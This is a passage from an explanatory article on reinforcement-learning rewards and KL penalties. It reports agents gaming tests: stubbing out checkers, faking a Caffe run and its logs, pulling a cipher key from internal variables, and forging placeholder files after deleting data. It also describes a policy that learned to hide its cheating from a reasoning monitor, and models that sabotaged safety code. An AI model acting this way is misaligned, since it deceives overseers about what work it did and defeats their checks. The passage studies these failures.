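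In the earlier example, a β of 0.05 was too weak to hold back the one-in-a-million response, and published recipes usually use lower values. With rewards between 0 and 1, dropping a penalty this weak removes little protection at the end of training. The penalty might still slow an exploit's spread long enough for someone to notice, but this calculation cannot measure that.

### Tests that a policy can pass without doing the task

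Most useful work has no single final answer to check against. The tasks in TMax use several kinds of test. Some require an exact text match, while others accept an image that is similar enough to a reference or a program that runs at least 1.3 times as fast as before. Others run the agent's program on random inputs and compare its results with a correct program's. A program that fails on one input in a thousand would pass a test of 100 random inputs about 90% of the time.

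A language model generated these tasks, and Ivison and colleagues did not validate them before training. They point out that the model still found a passing solution to most tasks. This makes it less likely that many tests were impossible to pass, but a solution can pass the tests without doing the task as intended.

The team lightly checked the trained 9-billion-parameter model's attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found cheating. The first version of the paper describes three tasks, with two dishonest attempts at each. In one, the agent replaced part of the checking code with a filter that did nothing. In another, it was supposed to train an image classifier with a program called Caffe, but it wrote a fake Caffe, invented the training logs and produced dummy model files. In the third, it wrote a substitute for a graphics program that printed fake output. The team had not seen this behaviour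 in the model before reinforcement learning.

A revised version of the paper reports two different cases. In one, the agent was asked to recover a cipher's key by analysing encrypted data, but it imported the key from the program's internal variables instead. In its written reasoning, the agent called this cheating, then justified it by saying that the instructions did not forbid it. In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand, reasoning that the evaluation would probably check only the final state.

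The two versions interpret the behaviour differently. In the first, the team concludes from the model's reasoning that it was trying to simplify tasks, not to fool the checker. In the revised version, the team says that the model appeared aware it had not done the task correctly, and that in the documents case it tried to fool the checker. All these attempts scored zero, so they did not inflate the benchmark result, but they show that a model trained with verifiable rewards can attempt exploits. The check did not include a model trained with a KL penalty, so it cannot show whether the penalty would have reduced these attempts.

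Some systems described as having rule-based or verified rewards also depend on another model's judgement. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* uses a language model to decide whether an agent's loosely worded answer matches the correct one. Matching answers is easier than rating quality, but the judge can still make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, training against a model judge without a penalty nearly destroyed accuracy on school mathematics, even though the judge had the correct solutions.

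*AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training agents for many kinds of task, combines rules with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model applies. The developers monitor attempts during training for signs of reward hacking, and use what they find to correct the rewards and create new training tasks. This repairs the proxy directly, but only after someone has recognised the exploit.

### Cheating in laboratories' own training

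Two of the largest developers have described exploits in environments from their own training pipelines. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a reasoning model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. It found two tricks that worked across many tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. Both relied on faults in the environment, and the reward was verifiable.

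The team used a second language model as a monitor to read the policy's reasoning and flag cheating, which worked much better than looking only at its actions. But when they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, it became another proxy for the policy to exploit, and the policy learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences of such cheating. They gave a model documents describing possible exploits, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned the exploits and also began to behave badly in unrelated tests, including attempts to sabotage code for safety research. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge and chose vulnerable environments,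 the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

The remedies they recommend are to prevent the exploits, to use more varied safety training, or to tell the model during training that exploits are acceptable in that setting. Telling the model this reduced the spread from exploits to other bad behaviour, apparently because the model no longer learned to associate the exploits with misconduct. These remedies change the environment, the training data or the prompt, and do not depend on keeping the policy near a reference.

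Exploitation has persisted in newer models. In June 2026 METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider the figures robust, but a more than twentyfold difference means that cheating was common enough on the longer tasks to largely determine the result.

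METR's figures do not show what penalties were used in training, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full reinforcement learning objectives of their leading models. Outsiders therefore do not know whether these objectives include a reference penalty, what value β takes, how often the developers replace the reference, or how much of the reward comes from tests, judge models and human preferences. A closed model that cheats may have been trained without a penalty, or with one too weak to matter, so its behaviour is not evidence for or against using one.
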